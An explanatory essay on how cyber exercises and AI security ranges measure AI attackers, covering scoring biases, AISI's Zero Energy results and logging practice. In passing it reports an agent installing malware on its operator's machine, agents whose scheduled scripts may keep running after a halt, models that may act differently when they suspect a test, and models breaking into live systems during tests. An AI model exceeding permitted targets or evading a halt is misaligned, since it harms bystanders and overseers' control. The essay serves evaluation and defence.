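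Leniency may have been reasonable, since the event was an experiment and the agents did no reported damage, but it leaves open who is responsible. A warning can change how a student behaves for the rest of the day, but with agents, somebody has to turn the warning into an instruction that all of them receive, including any that start later, and then check that they follow it.

An attacking agent can go wrong in the same way. At the national final, one of Borges's agents began installing malicious software on his own machine to learn what the software did. Borges laughed, The Star reports, but the same mistake would have been much more serious on a machine that also held a company's files.

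A written list of permitted targets is too weak a control by itself. Organisers can also configure the network to block an agent's traffic to any other address. This is harder with a commercial model than with a human attacker, because the agent needs an internet connection to the developer's servers to work. A firewall can allow that one connection and block the rest.

The white cell also needs a way to stop an agent without its cooperation. Cutting the connection to the model prevents new decisions, but programs the agent has already started or scheduled may keep running. Qweary, for example, had Swarnam write scripts and schedule them for later. The white cell could test this before play begins by ordering a halt, cutting the agent off and measuring how long all its attack traffic takes to stop.

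## What a score says about an AI attacker's real-world effectiveness

Suppose an AI attacker breaks into a student team's mail server and costs the team 200 points. A company's head of security reads about it and concludes that the same AI would get into the company's email. That may be true, but it follows from the score only if several other things are true:

- The AI caused the loss, and not a human operator, a referee's ruling or a mistake by the students.
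- The points measure something a real attacker would want.
- The company's network is about as hard to break into as the students' network.
- The company's staff would notice and respond about as well as the students did.
- The rules of the exercise made little difference to the result.
- One match is a fair sample of how the AI performs.
- The AI would behave the same way outside an exercise.

The last assumption is doubtful because current models often suspect that they are being tested, which could make them attack more freely or less.

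The head of security also has to decide what success means, since copying one contract takes less access than stopping a factory. Hwang and Bush (2015) argue in *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* that a system's security depends on who attacks it as well as on the system itself. By the same reasoning, an attacker's effectiveness depends on who is defending.

CISA's red team showed how much the defenders matter when it used the same methods on two real organisations at once, a government services body and a water operator. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the water operator's staff caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. Nobody at the government body responded, and the red team read the security staff's email to check whether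 anyone had noticed. The red team eventually took over the Windows domain at both organisations and reached their most sensitive systems. A referee would have recorded two successes for the whole assessment, but only one if scoring had stopped at the first intrusion.

### Which way each rule pushes the result

The table shows which way someone would probably err by treating an exercise result as a forecast. These directions are judgements, because no organiser appears to have measured a rule's effect by running the same match with and without it.

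| Rule or condition | How the attacker looks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers plant weaknesses | Too strong | A way in always exists |
| Simulated users open files on request | Too strong | Deception never fails |
| Defenders may not use commercial products or block addresses | Too strong | Many companies do both |
| Risky features must stay on | Too strong | A careful administrator would turn some off |
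| Defenders have only just received the network | Too strong | They do not know what is normal |
| The match lasts hours or days | Too weak | Slow methods do not pay |
| Scoring and support systems are off limits | Too weak | Intruders value such systems |
| Organisers ban flooding and night-time sabotage | Too weak | Real attackers use both |
| The attacker must try each technique on every team | Too weak | It cannot concentrate on the easiest victim |
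| Defenders know when the attack will start | Too weak | Real staff are rarely so alert |
| Deductions have a ceiling, and repeats do not count | Much like other strong attackers | Further damage adds nothing |
| Defenders lose points for shutting a service down | Unclear | It depends on the size of the penalty |
| The network is small and its traffic artificial | Unclear | Intruders and false alarms both stand out |

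Planted weaknesses may matter less than they seem to, because real organisations have plenty of their own. CISA's team got started at the government body through a web application that still had default passwords on several accounts. An exercise with a planted default password would have fairly measured an attacker's chances against that organisation, but greatly overstated them against a careful one.

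Some exercise networks are also more exposed than a company's would be. The access rules NSA published for CDX in 2017 let any address on the exercise network reach a school's login directory, a system companies normally keep off the public internet.

An exercise that assumes users will be deceived leaves out work that a real attacker may have to do. CISA's team had to gain the ability to send email from an internal address at the government body before its phishing gave it access to four workstations. A Locked Shields red team could have asked a simulated user to run the file.

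In a short match, a delayed attack can be scored as a failure. CISA (2024) describes an assessment in which its team took over one part of an organisation's network through an unpatched web server but got stuck because it had no passwords for the Windows part. The team got into the Windows part through a parallel phishing effort, found unprotected administrator passwords there and took control of everything. If the assessment had ended when the team first got stuck, a referee would have recorded that the organisation's most important systems were safe.

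The equal-treatment rule holds back an AI attacker less than a human one. A person who has to repeat an attack on five networks loses hours, but someone running an AI agent can start five copies. So the rule makes both look weaker than they are, but makes the AI look better than the person.

Score ceilings cause a different kind of error, because they hide differences between attackers. In CDX, an attacker who altered tokens on two servers had already pushed the server score to zero. By contrast, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the group Irregular predicted would be hardest, so the scale still has room for a stronger model.

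Artificial traffic could help either the attackers or the defenders. At the government body, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones. An exercise network with few ordinary users would produce fewer false alarms, making intruders easier to find. But students who have never seen the network on a normal day may not recognise an intruder's traffic as odd. Iannacone and Bridges describe a related problem with a large test of intrusion detectors that DARPA sponsored on a simulated network in 1998. They report that other researchers later found traces of the simulation in the data that could have biased the results.

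### Why the errors may not cancel

Some rules make a score overstate an attacker's real-world effectiveness and others make it understate it. These effects don't necessarily cancel out, because the rules affect different stages of an attack and attackers are good at different stages. The invented figures below describe two attackers in an exercise that gives both of them initial access and is so short that it halves each one's chance of reaching the objective.

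| | Attacker X | Attacker Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tricking someone at a real company | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of reaching the objective once inside | 25% | 60% |
| Real chance of success | 10% | 6% |
| Success rate in the exercise | 12.5% | 30% |

For X, the two errors almost cancel out. The same exercise makes Y look five times as effective as it is and ranks the two attackers in the wrong order. To correct for this, an organiser would need to know how each attacker performs at each stage, which a total score does not show.

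### One match, scored three ways

Suppose an AI attacker has six hours, from 10:00 to 16:00, to copy the finance director's mailbox. The organisers wrote this objective down beforehand. The attacker acts only on the mail server.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 | The attacker gets in as an ordinary user and reads the server's token |
| 70 | The attacker gains full control and alters the token |
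| 80 | The attacker starts copying the mailbox |
| 90 | The defenders notice the attacker |
| 98 | The copy finishes |
| 105 | The defenders take mail offline, which removes the attacker |
| 135 | The defenders bring mail back, and the attacker does not return |

Under the CDX token rules, the defenders lose 25 points from their server score for the token the attacker read and 50 for altering it. The attacker did not touch any workstations, so the defenders' score for the period is:

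0.70 × 25 + 0.30 × 100 = 47.5 per cent

That looks like a heavy defeat, but the defenders would have scored 100 per cent if the attacker had ignored the tokens and gone straight for the mailbox.

Judged by availability alone, the attack had almost no effect. Mail was down for 30 of 360 minutes, an uptime of 91.7 per cent. If mail was one of ten required services and the others all worked, the defenders' availability score is 99.2 per cent. The defenders caused the whole outage themselves and would have scored 100 per cent if they had never noticed the attacker, so on this measure the AI looks more effective because it was caught.

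Hwang and Bush recommend that a metric move consistently in one direction, so a decision maker can tell whether a higher value is better or worse. Availability does not meet this standard as a measure of the attacker, because a clumsy intruder who frightens the defenders into a shutdown can cause more downtime than a skilled one who steals everything quietly.

The attacker met its stated objective by finishing its copy of the mailbox at minute 98, with seven minutes to spare. The defenders had already noticed it by then. If they had removed it within two minutes of noticing it, the copy would have been incomplete, but a ten-minute response would have been two minutes too late. The water operator's response times covered about this range, so the same AI might have succeeded or failed there depending on which machine it was using.

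An attacker whose objective was to stay on the server until the next day, perhaps to alter an invoice that had not yet arrived, would have failed at minute 105.

| Measure | Result | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| CDX tokens | Defenders score 47.5% | The attacker did serious damage |
| Availability | Defenders score 99.2% | The attacker did almost no damage |
| Copy the mailbox | Done at minute 98 | The attacker succeeded |
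| Stay until the next day | Removed at minute 105 | The attacker failed |

Readers can calculate all four results from the event log, but they cannot reconstruct the log from a total. A CDX score of 47.5 per cent could also come from an attacker that had read tokens on three servers and controlled none of them.

A company can also use the log to assess its own defences. The attacker needed 20 minutes to get in and another 50 to take control. It went unnoticed for 70 minutes, and the defenders took 15 minutes to remove it after noticing it. A company that usually takes an hour to act on an alert can see that it would have lost the mailbox, and can estimate how much faster it would need to be.

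### Costs that attackers in a game do not pay

When Dobson and colleagues design an opponent for a military exercise, they consider its money, people and technology, including whether it could pay bribes or hire mercenaries. These details make the scenario more believable. However, the scoring schemes of CDX, Locked Shields and CCDC do not count the resources attackers use against them, so some choices that are sensible in a game would be reckless in a real attack.

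A CDX red team that the students noticed and threw out lost no points and could try again at once. A real intruder who is noticed may lose months of preparation, and the victim may share what it learned with the police and other companies. A criminal with a cheap AI attacker and thousands of possible victims can move on to the next one, so being noticed matters less to them, but it matters as much as ever to a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

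An attack that depends on an unknown software flaw may also stop working once a victim discovers the flaw and the software's maker fixes it, so human attackers tend to save their best tools for important targets. An AI that can easily find new flaws or build new tools has less reason to save its tools. But software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). If that continues, each flaw will be useful for less time.

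The person who runs the AI bears the legal risk. Even when repeating an attack costs little, each attempt gives investigators another chance to trace that person. Someone who uses a commercial model also leaves records with its developer. People who can download a model and run it themselves avoid leaving those records, and people in countries that will not prosecute them may not worry about being traced.

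A human team that waits three weeks for an administrator to log in has to be paid for those weeks or find other work, while an AI agent can check once an hour at very little cost. Short matches therefore probably understate an AI attacker's advantage over people, provided the agent can keep track of a long task, which agents have sometimes struggled to do.

The choice of victim may make the biggest difference. Suppose an AI has only a 2 per cent chance of getting into a typical company, and each attempt costs $168. An exercise with ten teams would most likely record no successes, and observers would call the AI weak. But a criminal could try 100 companies for $16,800 and have an 87 per cent chance of getting into at least one:

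1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

This assumes the attempts are independent, but a warning from one victim could help the others defend themselves. Attacking the same company 100 times would be less promising, because its staff would learn from the failures and the AI might keep missing the same opening.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals, but highly likely that it will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work on a larger scale.

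That change had not clearly shown up in the number of attacks by September 2026, when Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise comparable to the rise in patches. Criminals may have been slow to adopt the new models, safeguards may have stopped some of them, or victims may not have noticed the attacks. An exercise can at best show whether an attack would work, not how many people will try one.

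### What live exercises do well

The alternatives to these exercises also have problems. According to Hwang and Bush, researchers cannot experiment on a real network when the owner does not give reliable access, when the possible damage is unacceptable, or when the system is too complex to isolate what caused a result. CISA can attack a real organisation if the organisation agrees, but it cannot return the staff to the state they were in before the attack and try again with a different attacker.

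People in a live exercise can notice something odd, guess what the intruder wants, and respond in ways nobody programmed. This ability to adapt helped the water operator contain the first intrusion quickly, but eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* points out that containment did not close the other routes open to an attacker who gained a trusted account or a foothold inside.

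The defenders also have to keep services working, as a company does. If nobody uses a test network, its defenders can lock it down until it is almost impossible to attack, and no one objects when an attack breaks something. Students whose simulated users get angry have to compromise between security and keeping services usable.

Because the organisers set the rules in advance, outsiders can work out which way the rules are likely to bias the result. Everyone knows about CDX's ban on night-time sabotage, and it applied to every school, though it may be unrealistic. When a real intrusion fails, by contrast, investigators may never learn whether the company's defences stopped it or the intruder lost interest.

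Realism is a weaker argument. Dobson and colleagues judge it from the participants' point of view, considering details such as familiar rooms, normal work schedules and pressure from superiors. These details probably help defenders behave as they would at work, but participants can find an exercise convincing even if its network is much easier to break into than their own.

### The hardest range, without defenders

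On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models had no human help, and AISI had not planted a route for them to find.

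This was a much harder test than AISI's two earlier ranges, which were small, undefended networks where the attacker already had access. AISI reported that in an earlier round of tests, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved one of those ranges in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows networks for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators had a dedicated workstation, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and security software monitored the machines. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. They had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research network, which would give them control of its Windows systems.

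GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every run, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast and cost less than half as much. It took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A simple count of successes would have scored the two models equally.

Several features of the range made the attack easier than it would be at a well-run company. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and Windows protections that help prevent credential theft were also off because they worked badly on the simulated machines. The software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the externally facing machines.

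The attack was harder in other ways, because the range had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. The institute also thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results. Most organisations rely on cloud services, but the network had none, so the result is little evidence of how the models would attack them.

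The range's most important omission was a security team at Zero Energy, where no human or AI responded to incidents. An attacker that needs 15 hours gives defenders a lot of time to notice it, and the water operator's staff isolated machines within 20 minutes. The government body's staff did not respond at all, so a 15-hour attack might have gone as well there as it did on the range.

The result is therefore strong evidence that current models can find their own way through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they could do so while competent defenders were trying to remove them. The NCSC, which had helped review the range's security design, responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), arguing that the models' progress changes the risk for every organisation. That conclusion is reasonable even with these limits, because many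 organisations are easier to break into than Zero Energy and some have nobody monitoring their networks.

Testers could next put a blue team on the same range. Hwang and Bush suggest this kind of variation, running a scenario with and without active defenders. The difference in the AI's success rate would show how much the defenders contributed, which neither a range nor an ordinary exercise can show by itself.

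### Records a measurement exercise needs

Organisers who want to measure an AI attacker should write down its objective, a time limit and the criteria for success before play starts. Hwang and Bush recommend starting from objectives, working down to things testers can observe, and comparing the results with a known baseline. For an AI attacker, the baseline could be an older model and a human red team working on the same network. GPT-5.6 Sol served as a baseline on Zero Energy, where its failures showed that the task was not trivial.

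Hwang and Bush also allow testers to refine their measures as a project develops, because the first attempt is rarely right. This suits a technology still under development, but it is risky when people will use the result to judge how dangerous an attacker is. Organisers who changed the definition of success after seeing the result could make the AI look as strong or as weak as they liked. They can safely change it between events if they also report the results under the old definition.

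The raw log should stay separate from the points. For each attempt, including failures, it should record the time, the attacker's aim, whether the attempt worked, when the defenders noticed and what they did. *Scalable and automated Evaluation of Blue Team cyber posture in Cyber Ranges* (Bianchi, Bassetti and Spognardi, 2023) proposed standard forms that would capture most of this. Attackers would record the objective, method, target, start time and outcome of each attack. Defenders would record what they thought was happening, when they detected it and how they responded. Software would then match the two sets of reports.

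Bianchi and colleagues designed the forms to grade defenders, but they would also help measure attackers. If the defenders filed no report matching an attack, the attack probably went unnoticed, and any report of theirs that matches no attack is probably a false alarm. But both sides can be wrong about what happened, so the organisers would still need to check the forms against network traffic and each machine's records.

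The log of referees' interventions should include actions that involve no dispute or broken rule, such as pausing the attack, giving a hint or restarting a server. An analyst can then exclude matches where the white cell rescued one side, or at least check whether those matches change the result. Where possible, referees should rule on a finding without knowing whether it came from a person or an AI, since they may expect more from one than the other.

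Organisers should publish the results under several definitions of success, because the choice of definition can change the result. In the 2025 study of AI agents attacking and defending each other's machines, the defenders' clear lead disappeared when they had to keep services fully available. For an AI attacker, the definitions could include gaining any access, taking full control, reaching the objective, and reaching it before anyone noticed. If the AI does well on all four, readers do not have to agree on which matters most.

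Blocking an agent's traffic to outside addresses protects other people's systems. It also helps keep the score accurate, because an agent that could reach those addresses might find help there. According to Martin, in the summer of 2026 AI models from four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, got into live systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

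The hardest requirement to meet is running enough matches. Suppose organisers want to know how much assuming that an AI's deception works raises its score, so they give it a way in for half of the matches and make it find its own for the rest. If its true success rates were 30 and 10 per cent, they would need about 60 matches of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Locked Shields had 16 teams in 2026, and the CCDC final had 11. Organisers could combine several years of results, but the AI models would change over that time. They could instead run many matches against AI defenders and fewer against people, and use the matches against people to check whether the AI defenders respond similarly.
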